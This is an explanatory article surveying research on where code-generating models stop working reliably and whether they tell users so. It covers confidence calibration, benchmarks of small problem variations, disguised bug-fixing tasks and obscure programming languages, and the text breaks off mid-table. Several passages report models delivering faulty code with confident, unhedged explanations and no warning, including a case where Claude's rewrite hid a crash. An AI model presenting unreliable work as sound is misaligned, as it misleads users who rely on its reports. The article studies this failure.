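# Code generation models outside their reliable range, and whether they say so

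## What it means for a request to fall outside a code model's range

A code generation model is a large language model, trained on a great deal of text and source code, that writes software from a description in ordinary language or from existing code. Programmers use such models to write functions, translate programs between languages and repair bugs. The code usually works. When it doesn't, the response often sounds just as confident, and the user has to find the fault without help. Researchers study which requests a model gets right and whether users can tell from its response when it has got one wrong.

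In an example from December 2025, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits asked three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer. All three returned the same Python function, which also adds one. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* explains that the two functions differ when the result is too large for a C integer, which has a fixed size. The C language doesn't define what happens then, so the number may wrap round, the program may crash, or something else may happen. Python integers have no maximum, so the Python function returns the larger number. None of the three models pointed out the difference.

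Whether the Python code is wrong is arguable. The two functions agree on every input for which C defines a result, and the engineer adds that an exact translation is impossible without knowing what the C developer expected at overflow. The translation breaks any other part of the software that relied on the number wrapping round, but nobody will notice if the input never came near the limit. The missing warning is harder to excuse, since one sentence would have let the user decide whether the difference mattered.

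The same post describes a case in which the code was plainly wrong. Vendetect, a tool that finds plagiarised source code, had crashed on a developer's machine, and the developer asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function, rewrote it, and submitted the change with a long, detailed explanation that contained no hedging. The crash went away, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in upper and lower case, which the developer's file system treated as identical.

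These anecdotes don't show how often such things happen, but they illustrate two separate failures, wrong code and a missing warning. Either can occur without the other. A model can attach a needless warning to a correct program, or deliver a faulty one with an accurate note about where it is likely to break. *Flagging* means telling the user that the code may be wrong or that the request may be impossible. *Abstaining* means giving no code at all, for instance by answering "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, uses the term more broadly to include expressions of uncertainty. The narrower definition is useful for code because a user can still run a program that comes with a warning.

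The field has no standard technical term for a request that is "out of range". "Out-of-distribution" is common, but it means "unlike the training data", which is only one reason a model can fail on a request. "Knowledge boundary" is closer. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a piece of knowledge securely inside a model's boundary if the model gives the right answer with a probability above a stated threshold, however the question is worded. A code model's *range* can be defined similarly, as the set of requests for which a given model, with given tools and a given prompt, produces correct code at or above a stated rate. Any request outside that set is out of range, and raising the required rate from 90% to 99% shrinks the set.

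To find where a model's range ends, researchers need *reference tasks*, programming tasks whose correct behaviour they know and on which they have recorded the model's result. A range measured on one type of task may not extend to another, even inside the same codebase. JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* tested models that other groups had tuned for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. It gave them three other kinds of task in Django, the web framework that supplies almost half of the benchmark's standard subset. The tuned models had improved a great deal on SWE-bench, but on the other Django tasks and on a separate set of self-contained puzzles, they got worse more often than they got better.

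### How a model writes code, and how tests judge it

A language model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the request, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this with the longer text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) let this loop run until the output reached a marker such as the start of another function. The loop does not run the program, but many current tools do and feed the result back to the model, which is one reason a model's range depends on the tools used with it.

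The probabilities therefore measure how likely each token is, not whether the finished program is correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show two programs that a model wrote for the same task. The working program compares every pair of elements in a list, and the failing one compares only neighbours. The two had about the same average token probability, and each line of the failing program is a likely line of code.

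Judging a finished program requires tests, which pair inputs with the outputs the program should produce. Comparing its text with a reference solution doesn't work, because many different programs can do the same job. For the HumanEval benchmark, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 Python problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and counted a program as correct if it passed the tests.

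Code can pass its tests and still be incorrect, though. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, and almost every score fell, in the worst case by 28.9%. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured the problem more directly. In a sample of 300 problems, an average of 8.27% of incorrect solutions passed every test, and 2.11% still did after more tests were generated. The rate seems low for small repairs to code that almost works. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), LeetCode's full judge rejected only 4 of 216 patches that had passed a benchmark's own tests.

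Tests can also fail correct code. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) found that 6.89% of generated lines identical to the original line in a real project failed the project's tests, because the tests were "flaky" and their results depended on network conditions or the order of execution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the tasks come from real software projects and that the broken ones are too strict, too vague or misleading. Any boundary that researchers draw with tests is therefore imprecise in both directions.

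The usual score is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model passes the tests. With k = 1 it is just the success rate of a single attempt. For larger k, Chen and colleagues generate n programs for each problem (they used n = 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. Take a problem on which 1 program in 200 passes. Drawing 100 of the 200 catches that program half the time, so pass@100 is 0.5, although pass@1 is 0.005. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.005)^100, gives 0.39, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.)

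A high pass@100 is little use to someone without tests, who has a hundred programs and no way to find a correct one. Users need to know whether a model's passing programs can be told from its failing ones, but as Rathnasuriya and Yang point out, even pass@1 measures only how often the model succeeds.

### Unfamiliar, too hard, impossible

Current models rarely fail on familiar problems. For *PerfArena* (2026), Rua, Mersha and colleagues tested 13 models on 99 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, in seven programming languages, with one attempt each. The tests were completed in November 2026. Pass@1 ranged from 88.5% for gpt-5.4-mini, a small model, to 99.7% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, or about two failures in 693 programs. The average across all 13 models was 96.8%. The problems and many of their best solutions are public, and Rua and colleagues write that they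 are almost certainly in the models' training data. These scores therefore reflect performance well within the models' range and are weak evidence of how they perform at its edge.

A request can fall outside a model's range because it is *unfamiliar*, meaning too unlike anything in the training data. Companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot measure how far a new request lies from it. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by listing every arithmetic formula with up to six operations in a small made-up language. They placed the formulas on a map where those with similar structure lie close together, then trained models on formulas from the central 80% of the map and tested them on the outer 20%. Performance dropped by more than 30%. Arithmetic formulas are very different from ordinary software, so the size of the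 drop may not transfer. For commercial models, researchers have to use a proxy for distance. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), for example, tests models on obscure programming languages and uses results in mainstream languages as the baseline.

A request can also be *too hard*. In the same LeetCode test, gpt-5.4-mini fell from 99% on the problems that the site rates Easy to 73% on those it rates Hard. Rua and colleagues also set ten heavier tasks from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a collection of complete programs that stress a computer's processor and memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on these and gpt-5.4-mini scored 34.3%. Another model, glm-5.3-flash, fell from 97.1% on LeetCode to 31.4%. These programs are just as public as the LeetCode problems, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the fall. Some of the passes are doubtful, too. Programs for one task are meant to build large binary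 trees, but four accepted ones calculated the answer with a formula instead. In ordinary use, difficulty and unfamiliarity overlap because hard problems tend to be rare, and a user who sees a single failure can't tell which caused it.

The remaining possibility is that the request is *impossible*, meaning that no correct program exists for it as worded. Examples include a request to sort any list without moving its elements and a request that insists on a library function that doesn't exist. Surveys of question answering make a similar distinction. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates what one model doesn't know from what no human knows, and Wen and colleagues separate reasons for abstaining that lie in the model from reasons that lie in the query. A better model may produce working code for an unfamiliar or hard request, but pass@k on an impossible request will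 always be zero, so tests can only measure how the model responds. The C translation is a borderline case because it is impossible to get exactly right until the user supplies one missing fact, and easy afterwards.

### Why a confidence score needs two virtues

A warning can be a sentence or a *confidence score*, a number treated as the model's estimate of how likely its code is to be correct. Researchers calculate the score from token probabilities, ask the model for a percentage, or sample several programs and measure how far they agree. A user, or a tool acting for the user, can then accept only the programs that score above a chosen cut-off. *Coverage* is the share of requests for which a program is accepted.

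*Calibration* is agreement between the scores and the success rate. Spiess and colleagues explain it with weather forecasts, which are well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, 80% of the programs given a score of 0.80 should work.

*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank working programs above failing ones. It is usually measured by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of working programs scoring above a cut-off against the share of failing programs scoring above it, as the cut-off varies. Equivalently, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen working program scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

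The *Brier score* mixes the two. It is the squared difference between each program's confidence score and its outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), averaged over all the programs, so a lower score is better.

Suppose two models each write programs for the same 100 requests, and 60 of each model's programs pass. Model A assigns every program a confidence of 0.60. Model B assigns 0.95 to the programs that pass and 0.90 to those that fail.

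| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 60 passing programs | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Score on the 40 failing programs | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | perfect | poor |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | about 0.33 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the programs marked 0.60 work. Its Brier score is (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24. Model B's is (60 × 0.05² + 40 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.3255, almost all of it from the 40 failures marked 0.90. Model A therefore has the better Brier score. But it gives every program the same number, the overall success rate, which contains no information about any particular program. Spiess and colleagues use this "unskilled" predictor as their baseline and warn that it will score as near perfect on some measures of calibration alone.

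Someone using these scores to decide which programs to trust can either accept all 100 of Model A's programs, 40 of them broken, or accept none. Because Model B's scores discriminate between working and broken programs, a cut-off between 0.90 and 0.95 accepts all 60 working programs and no broken ones, which is 60% coverage with no errors.

But the user has to know where to put the cut-off, and Model B's scores don't show where it should be. Taken at face value, scores that discriminate perfectly can lead to worse decisions than scores that don't discriminate at all. Suppose that reviewing a program takes 5 minutes and always finds the fault, and that a missed fault adds 30 minutes of work. Review then saves time on average whenever the chance of failure is above one in six. A user who trusts Model B's scores sees failure chances of 5% and 10%, reviews nothing, and loses 40 × 30 = 1,200 minutes.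 Model A's user sees a 40% chance every time and reviews everything, which takes 500 minutes. Scores that were both well calibrated and perfectly discriminating would send only the 40 failing programs to review, which would take 200 minutes.

Model B's defect is easier to fix than Model A's. Given enough reference tasks, a developer can learn that a score of 0.95 from Model B means the program works and 0.90 means it fails, and rescale the scores accordingly. Spiess and colleagues tried rescaling on real models, whose scores rank programs far less neatly than Model B's, and found that it could take more than 64 tasks with known outcomes before the new scores beat the baseline. No number of reference tasks would help with Model A, because all 100 programs have the same score of 0.60 and would still share a single score after rescaling.

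## One solved problem in many small variations

A model may solve a programming problem but fail on the same problem with a different number in it. *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs* (Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, 2025) looks for such cases with a benchmark called Turbulence, in which each problem comes in a hundred versions that differ only in one or more values. The work first appeared online in 2023 with five models, and the 2025 journal version expanded this to 22.

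### From one template to a hundred problems

Every problem starts as a *template*, a written task with gaps for values. One template asks for a function that takes a list of integers and returns the sum of all even integers from position p1 to position p2, inclusive, or 0 if there are none. Setting p1 to 1 and p2 to 8 gives one request, and setting them to 100 and 200 gives another. Honarvar and colleagues call the set of requests that come from one template a *neighbourhood*.

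The table below applies the template to three pairs of positions in the list 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 1, 2, 12, 5. Python counts positions from 0, so position 1 holds the 4. A Python slice, which cuts out part of a list, stops just before its second number, so a programmer has to write 1:9 to include position 8. The last column gives the result when the second number is one too low.

| Positions | Numbers in that range | Correct sum | Sum if the code drops the last position |
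|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 1, 2, 12 | 42 | 30 |
| 7 to 8 | 2, 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 to 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

With positions 100 and 200, the same slip would lose only one number out of 101. A quick test would miss the slip whenever that number was odd.

Each template has a matching *test oracle*, which judges the code automatically and has gaps for the same values. The oracle first checks that the function has valid syntax and the right name and number of arguments. Then it runs a fixed set of tests. One test for this template gives the function a list of odd numbers, for which the correct output is 0. A function that always returned 0 would pass that test, so the oracle also generates random inputs and compares the function's output with that of a reference solution. Code counts as correct only if it passes every stage.

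Honarvar and colleagues wrote 60 templates themselves so that models couldn't repeat answers from their training data. Two experienced Python programmers then solved one version of every template, which led the researchers to clarify the wording of 10 templates and repair 10 oracles. Most of the values that fill the templates are random, with numbers of up to three digits, but the researchers picked some edge cases by hand.

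Turbulence contains 6,000 requests, with 100 versions of each template. Each model answered every request five times at each of two *temperatures*. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. One temperature was 0, at which the model should always pick the most probable token, and the other was the developer's default for that model. The experiment produced 1.32 million responses.

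### Five attempts at every request

Turbulence gives a model three scores for each neighbourhood. *Accuracy* is the share of all the model's programs that pass. *Correctness potential* is the share of versions the model solves at least once in five attempts, and *consistent correctness* is the share it solves all five times.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of the 100 versions in a neighbourhood, and 450 of the 500 programs pass, which is an accuracy of 0.9. If the 50 failures are all five attempts at ten versions, correctness potential and consistent correctness are also 0.9, and retrying is useless for one request in ten. If 50 different versions fail once each, correctness potential is 1 because the model solves every version at least once, but consistent correctness drops to 0.5 because only half the versions pass every time. A user who retries would then get a working program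 fairly soon.

Honarvar and colleagues use these patterns to sort neighbourhoods into four groups. "Perfect success" means that every program passes, and "perfect failure" means that none does. "Stochastic failure" means that some programs fail but the model solves every version at least once. "Inconsistent generalisation" means that the model solves some versions but fails at least one in all five attempts. *Mixed* is a shorter name for such a neighbourhood. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024, the 60 neighbourhoods divided as follows.

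| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect success | 26 | 13 |
| Stochastic failure | 10 | 26 |
| Inconsistent generalisation (mixed) | 21 | 19 |
| Perfect failure | 3 | 2 |

No model had more than 27 perfect neighbourhoods or fewer than 19 mixed ones at either temperature. CodeGemma-7B, a small model from Google, had 52 mixed neighbourhoods at its default temperature. The usual averages look much better. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and two Claude 3.5 models all had a median accuracy above 0.95. GPT-4o was one of the best models in the test, and only about 16% of its programs failed.

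Across the 44 pairings of model and temperature, 34% of the results for the six templates that involve adding numbers were perfect successes and 36% were mixed. The paper doesn't break down the sum-of-even-integers results by position.

Testing a model on one problem doesn't show whether it can solve small variations of that problem. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had to write a function that counts the rectangular blocks within a grid that contain exactly p integers. All five of its programs were correct when p was 107, and all five were wrong when p was 111. One of the wrong programs counted only the non-zero entries in each block, so it would work on any grid without zeros. If these results reflect the model's true success rates, it is reliable on only one of two requests that most users would consider equally easy.

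If a model succeeds at a request five times out of five, a user has only weak evidence that its success rate on that request is at least 90%, let alone 99%. A model with a true success rate of only 55% would still succeed on all five attempts about one time in 20.

### Most of the failing programs run

On average, 35.3% of the responses in Turbulence failed. Syntax errors accounted for 0.8 percentage points of this, and crashes during execution for 0.1. Wrong output accounted for 32.5 points, or more than nine failures in ten, so most of the faulty programs gave the user no error message.

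Many of the wrong answers involved the ends of a range, and failures clustered where the range started at 0 or where its ends were equal or differed by 1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model from Alibaba, had to write a function that adds up a number's divisors from 3 to 4, inclusive. Its function returned 0 for every input, although the correct answer for the number 3 is 3. Returning 0 would be correct if the range excluded its ends, since no integer lies strictly between 3 and 4.

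Other programs solved a different problem from the one in the request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write a program that returns the positive integers from position 0 to position 1 of a list. For the list 4, 6, 8, the answer is 4 and 6, but the program treated the numbers at those positions as the ends of a range and returned 4, 5 and 6. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to write a program that checks whether a list contains at most five pairs of anagrams. Its program counted groups instead of pairs, so it would count four words that are anagrams of each other as one group, although they form six pairs. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), which examines tasks that models consistently fail, also lists edge cases and mistaking a task for another type of problem among the main causes of failure.

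### Noise, odd values or a failure to generalise

A mixed neighbourhood could have several explanations, and the design separates them only in part.

The repeated attempts are meant to catch *sampling noise*, the luck involved in picking tokens at random, and they clearly catch some of it. In one case GPT-4o answered the same request with four correct programs and one incorrect one, even at temperature 0. Honarvar and colleagues suggest that small numerical differences in the hardware may be responsible. With only one attempt, this request might have been classed as beyond the model.

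But five attempts are too few to rule out noise. If a model has a probability p of solving each version, the chance that it fails a given version all five times is (1 − p)^5. With p = 0.9, this happens to one version in 100,000. With p = 0.5, it happens to one in 32, and about 96% of neighbourhoods with a hundred versions would contain at least one such failure. The neighbourhood would then count as mixed, although every version is equally hard for the model. The contrast between 107 and 111 could also be noise, because in such a neighbourhood the model would solve about three versions every time and fail about three every time by chance.

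When GPT-4o's temperature fell from the default to 0, the number of perfect neighbourhoods doubled from 13 to 26 and the number of stochastic failures fell from 26 to 10, while the number of mixed neighbourhoods barely changed. This is some further evidence that noise caused most of the stochastic failures and something else caused most of the mixed results. However, five attempts at temperature 0 are close to one attempt repeated five times. If a wrong program is only slightly more probable than a correct one, the model may write the wrong one every time. A more convincing test would be to take each version that failed five times at the default temperature and run it another 20 times. A version with a 50% success rate would have about a one in a million chance of failing all 20.

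Unusual values explain some of the failures, but not all of them, since neither 107 nor 111 looks unusual. Honarvar and colleagues included requests such as one for all the elements "from index 0 to index 1, both exclusive". Nothing lies between those positions, so the correct function always returns an empty list. They concede that a human programmer is unlikely to ask for this, but argue that software now writes many of the prompts that models receive, and software doesn't avoid silly values. The published scores combine the hand-picked values with the random ones, so they don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from requests that a person might make.

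A different value can also make the problem harder, even though the request looks the same. One template asks for the number of subsets of size p in a set. Most of the models wrote code that used too much time or memory when p was above 60. GPT-4o's program for p = 90 uses an obvious method, which is to build a list of every subset and count it. This works for a small set, but a set of 100 elements has about 17 trillion subsets of size 90. Python has a built-in function that calculates the number directly.

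The oracle may also be causing some failures. The two programmers solved only one version of each template, so they could have missed an ambiguity that matters only for certain values. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* attributes many failures on the hard part of BigCodeBench, another Python benchmark, to vague prompts paired with tests that accept only one reading.

The remaining explanation, which Honarvar and colleagues set out to test, is that the model hasn't learned a method that works for any value. The evidence makes this plausible for some neighbourhoods, but the number of mixed neighbourhoods can't be treated as the number of failures to generalise.

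### Rewriting problems for newer models

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier. Honarvar and colleagues wanted to include o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but lacked access and couldn't afford it. Current models may no longer struggle with problems this small.

Unlike Turbulence, which changes the correct answer but keeps the wording, most tests from 2026 change the wording or the surrounding code and keep the correct behaviour the same. Others switch to an obscure programming language or turn a classic problem into an impossible one. A lower score on the changed version suggests that the model relied on recognising the familiar one. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) recommends making such a check a standard part of evaluating code models.

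The most informative of these tests uses real software. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested *coding agents*, models with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. They started from SWE-bench Verified, the standard subset of 500 SWE-bench bug reports. These bugs come from public projects, so a model may remember the files or even the fix. To check for this, the team gave models parts of each bug report but no access to the code. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks before, and could recall details of the actual patch or its tests for more than 18%.

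They then disguised the tasks in four ways. They reworded the bug report, renamed files, functions and classes, shuffled the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved identically. The renaming was consistent across a project, so if "Query" became "Ledger" and "Set" became "Suite", the class QuerySet became LedgerSuite. They kept a shuffled or rewritten version only if it passed the tests that the original passed and still contained the bug.

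With all four disguises in place, the share of bugs fixed on the first attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On 500 tasks, that is a net loss of 30 to 72 fixes. Renaming reduced fixes more than any other single disguise. The agents also took more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project rather than editing or testing it.

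The disguises might simply make the tasks harder, since a programmer can infer something about databases from the name "QuerySet" but not from "LedgerSuite". To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues applied the same disguises to bug reports written after the models' release. The agents again needed more steps, but their success rate held up. This makes familiarity the better explanation for the drop on the older tasks, although the comparison isn't exact because the newer tasks involve different bugs. None of the four models is a 2026 flagship, and three are small, cheap versions, so the drop may be smaller for the strongest models.

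Simple rewording can have a similar effect on small problems. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing HumanEval lowered pass@1 from 96.3% to 89.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 95.7% to 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 96.3% when the description changed but the function name stayed the same, so the name change accounted for its whole loss. This may be a sign of memorisation, but a good name also describes what the function should do, so changing it can remove useful information.

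The same work found almost no average change on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Results on many individual problems did change, but gains and losses were about equally common and cancelled out. *SPARK* (2026) found that nearly every type of rewording raised the scores of three models on LiveCodeBench. Gemini 2.5 gained 4.8% when statements were turned into questions, but that was the least faithful type of rewording, with just under 80% of the rewrites keeping the original meaning. Rewording can evidently move a request into a model's range as well as out of it.

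When a small change to a problem alters the correct behaviour, a model can also go wrong by answering the old problem. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) asked models to write tests for 22,374 variants of existing programs. When a variant behaved differently from the original, over 99% of the tests that failed on it passed on the original program, which means they checked for the old behaviour. Writing tests is a different task from writing programs, but the mistake resembles solving a familiar problem instead of the one requested.

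Researchers can also search for variations that make models fail. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) describes a system in which a panel of models attempts a problem, and another model studies their solutions to find one feature of the wording that all the successful models rely on. A single edit to that feature can then make them all fail. This is an efficient way to find problems outside the reliable range of several models, but because the system selects for failure, its results can't show how often models would fail on an ordinary variation.

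### No score for a warning

None of these scores reflects what a model tells the user about its code. Turbulence asks for Python code between triple backticks and tests only that code, discarding any warning outside the backticks. The disguised SWE-bench tasks are scored from the final state of the project's files, so a caveat in the agent's closing message doesn't affect the score. The panel system records each attempt as solved, wrong or an error, with no separate category for wrong answers that came with a warning.

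Turbulence offers a little evidence about abstaining, because it has a category for responses that contain no function. Only 0.16% of responses fell into it on average, compared with an overall failure rate of 35.3%. However, the prompt had told the models to provide code. The scores also don't show whether Llama-3.1-405B attached any warning to its five wrong programs for 111 that it left off its five correct programs for 107.

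## Familiar problems in unfamiliar programming languages

Changing a number or a name in a request usually keeps it close to problems the model has seen. Changing the programming language can move it much further away while leaving the problem itself the same. If the model then fails, unfamiliarity is the obvious explanation, but a researcher first has to show that the language is unfamiliar to the model.

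### Holding data back, or counting repositories

The most direct way is to control the model's training data. In *SimSCOOD*, Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2024; first online in 2022) did this for *fine-tuning*, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of one task. They removed about 3% of the examples, all sharing some property, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and tested it on programs with the missing property. The property could be a certain length, a piece of syntax such as the keyword `true`, or membership of a cluster of programs that do similar things.

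The largest of the four models tested was Meta's Code Llama with 13 billion parameters. When writing code from a description, it kept 72% of its full-data score if programs of middling length were missing from the training data, but only 24% if the shortest or longest programs were missing. Putting back half of the missing examples, about 1.5% of the whole set, raised the 24% to 63%. The training method also mattered. CodeT5, a smaller model, scored zero on the shortest and longest programs when fine-tuning changed all its weights, but kept 25% of its normal score with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones.

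These figures may exaggerate the loss of working code, because Hajipour and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it matched the reference token for token. A working program written another way counted as a failure. They also controlled only the last stage of training. Scores dropped even though all four models had already been trained on similar programs in the large code collections used to build them.

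Outsiders can't use this method on closed models, nor can they use detectors that compare a new request with the training data. *EsoLang-Bench* uses the number of GitHub repositories tagged with a language's name as a proxy for how much of that language was in the training data. In May 2026, Python had 684,596 such repositories. The benchmark's five obscure languages had 2,028 (Brainfuck), 125 (Whitespace), 86 (Befunge-98), 25 (Unlambda) and 11 (Shakespeare).

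How rare Brainfuck appears depends heavily on what one counts. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, counted files by extension and found Brainfuck about 100,000 times rarer than Python, while repository tags suggest it is about 340 times rarer. Some of the tagged repositories probably contain a Brainfuck interpreter written in a more common programming language and very little Brainfuck. Brainfuck is rare by both counts, but neither measures how much of it a company used in training.

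### Eighty exercises in five languages

*EsoLang-Bench* consists of 80 exercises in four tiers of 20, from adding two integers (Easy) to counting the pairs of numbers in a list that are out of order (Extra-Hard). To solve an exercise, a program must print exactly the right output on all six of its tests. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship that spring, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B, two Chinese models, missed one each.

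The five obscure languages began as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, and execution can move left, right, up or down. A Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. All five can in principle express any computation, so none of the requests is impossible.

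The second exercise asks for a program that reads a line of text and prints it. In Python, that is

```
print(input())
```

and in Brainfuck it is

```
,[.,]
```

Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, with a pointer to the current cell. The comma reads one character into that cell and the full stop prints it. The brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell contains 0. The comma sets the cell to 0 when the input runs out, so the program reads a character, then prints it and reads the next until there are none left.

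This is shorter than the Python, but adding two integers is harder. The only addition command adds 1 to a cell. The input "12" arrives as two characters with the codes 49 and 50. One of the tests has the answer 300, which doesn't fit in a cell. A correct program has to turn characters into digits, keep each digit in its own cell, carry from one to the next, handle minus signs and turn the result back into characters.

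Each model received the language's documentation and gave one response per problem. The best score by any model in any of the five languages was 5 out of 80, by OpenAI's o4-mini on Befunge-98. GPT-5.4 solved two problems each in Brainfuck, Befunge-98 and Shakespeare, and none in the other two. The 11% in the abstract comes from a setup in which GPT-5.4 could revise its Befunge-98 programs up to five times after seeing the test results. No model solved a problem above the Easy tier in any setup. With eight attempts at every problem, GPT-5.4's average over the five languages rose only from 1.5% to 2.5%, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the low scores.

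Adding three solved examples to the prompt barely helped. *EsoLang-Bench* reports a gain of 0.8 percentage points, but in its results table the number of solved problems across all models and languages rose only from 26 to 31 out of 2,000, a gain of 0.25 points. *EsoLang-Bench* also states that the examples reveal no solutions to scored problems, yet it lists three of the 80 exercises as the examples for each language. Copying those examples would have solved 75 problems, so either the list is wrong or the models mostly failed to copy working programs from their prompts.

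In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts broke the rules of the language and never ran, so a user would see an error message at once. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15–20% failed that way, and more often the program ran but printed the wrong answer. A model's failures may therefore be harder to spot in a language it is slightly familiar with.

The zero for Whitespace deserves some suspicion. Models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when the prompt forbade it. In one place the paper describes the interpreter as ignoring visible characters, which is the normal rule in Whitespace, and in another as rejecting any program that contains them. Under the stricter rule, a stray label would sink an otherwise correct program. (Under the normal rule an English sentence can still do damage, because the spaces between its words count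 as instructions.)

### The same exercises for coding agents

The agent study, by three researchers, two of whom also built *EsoLang-Bench*, tested six coding agents on the same exercises in four of the languages. It left out Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems (98.8%) as an agent, compared with 2.5% in a single response.

The model, its reasoning setting ("xhigh"), and the requirement to pass all six tests stayed the same, but most of the rest of the protocol changed.

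| | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | none | Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a shell and file editing |
| Running code before submitting | impossible | unlimited runs in a local interpreter |
| Scored attempts per problem | 1 | up to 3 |
| Feedback on a scored attempt | none | test results, without the inputs or expected outputs |
| Memory between problems | none | one session for all 80, with all files kept |
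| Output limit | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Temperature | 0.2 | the tool's default |
| Language notes | documentation with sample programs | a reference card with common code patterns |
| Instructions | write code and nothing else | test thoroughly and use every attempt |
| Limit on each program run | 10 seconds | 10 million steps |

The two scores alone can't show which of these differences mattered. But feedback by itself explains little of the jump. When GPT-5.4 could revise its Brainfuck programs up to five times without an agent's tools, it solved only 5 of the 80 problems, even though it saw the inputs and expected outputs of the tests that decided its score, which is more than the agents saw. Luck doesn't explain the jump either, since two further agent sessions solved 78 and 79.

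Judging from the agents' logs, a better explanation is that the strongest agents mostly stopped writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 themselves. They instead wrote Python scripts that printed the programs, a technique Sharma and colleagues call *metaprogramming*.

Suppose a Brainfuck program keeps a carried digit in cell 12 and the pointer is at cell 3. Someone writing by hand has to type nine `>` symbols to get there and recount them whenever the layout changes. In a generator script, the agent can write something like `move_to(carry)` and have Python calculate the distance. It can also write functions for copying a number or printing it in decimal, and reuse them in every later program.

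Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 switched to this method mid-session. It wrote the first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and the one for echoing a line was five characters long. Its handwritten program for adding two integers was 1,884 characters long and failed. Opus then built a small Python library that printed a 24,500-character program, which passed all six tests, and it kept using the library for later problems. If a correct program has to be anywhere near that long, writing it in a single response without running it is a very different task from the one the agents faced.

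To check that the generators caused the success, Sharma and colleagues forbade them. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29 and Opus from 64 to 27. The choice of Python made little difference, because GPT-5.4 solved 77 with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust. (Opus managed 63 and 55.)

The ban didn't quite isolate the effect of generators. The paper describes everything else as unchanged, but according to its appendix, the researchers enforced the ban by taking away the agents' shell. Agents used a shell command to try out programs locally, so they may have lost some of their ability to test as well. Losing generators probably accounts for most of the drop, but the experiment can't show exactly how much.

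The hidden tests are part of a public dataset, so the agents might have looked up the answers. The researchers relied on isolated workspaces and written instructions to prevent this. The generators the agents left behind contain real code for reading, adding and printing numbers, which is fairly good evidence that the agents didn't look up answers.

### Working code helped where advice didn't

The tools helped some models much more than others. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

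| | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
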